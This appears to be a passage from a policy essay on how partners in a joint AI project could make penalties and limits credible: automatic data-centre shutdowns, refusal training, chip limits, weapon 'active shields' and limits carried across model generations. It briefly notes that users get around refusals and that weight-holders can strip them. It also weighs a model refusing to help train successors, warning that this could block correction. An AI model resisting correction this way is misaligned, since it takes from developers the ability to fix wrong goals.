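A penalty is more believable if nobody has to decide to impose it. Patell and Guest describe *automatic degradation*, in which a breach would lock or destroy important assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. They compare it with the UN sanctions on Iran. If a member of the 2015 agreement reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A joint AI project could similarly use data centres that shut down unless the partners renewed their consent.

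Such a system would need reliable evidence of a breach. A partner might fake the evidence to punish the leader, or a faulty sensor might shut down a hospital's AI service. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of strong commitment devices. Letting someone cancel the penalty would prevent some of these accidents, but a dominant leader could then pressure that person.

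The last possibility is to build limits into the AI systems. A model might be trained to refuse to help its owner threaten another country's independence, or chips might be designed not to run models with certain dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest report that the chip technology might still take several years to develop. Developers can already train models to refuse, but users often find ways around the refusals, and anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply. The leader would have the weights, so its partners would need proof that it had not altered the model after they inspected it.

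Limits on a model would also have to cover what it invents. A system that refused to plan an attack might still help design a new material that made attacks easier. Banning all such research would remove much of the reason for building the system.

For weapons, Patell and Guest discuss *active shields*, which could fire only in response to an attack. These might reassure a rival that feared a first strike, if they were a large enough part of the arsenal and neither side could fool them about who had attacked. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that enters a particular country's airspace, would be harder to fool because the missile only has to detect its own location. But neither kind of limit would give the partners any say over an AI project.

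AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a limit on one generation may not last. A model could in principle refuse to help train any successor without the same limit, but this would have to work across many generations, and nobody knows how to do it reliably. Even if it worked, it could be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a limit they could never remove might preserve a mistake as well as the promise.
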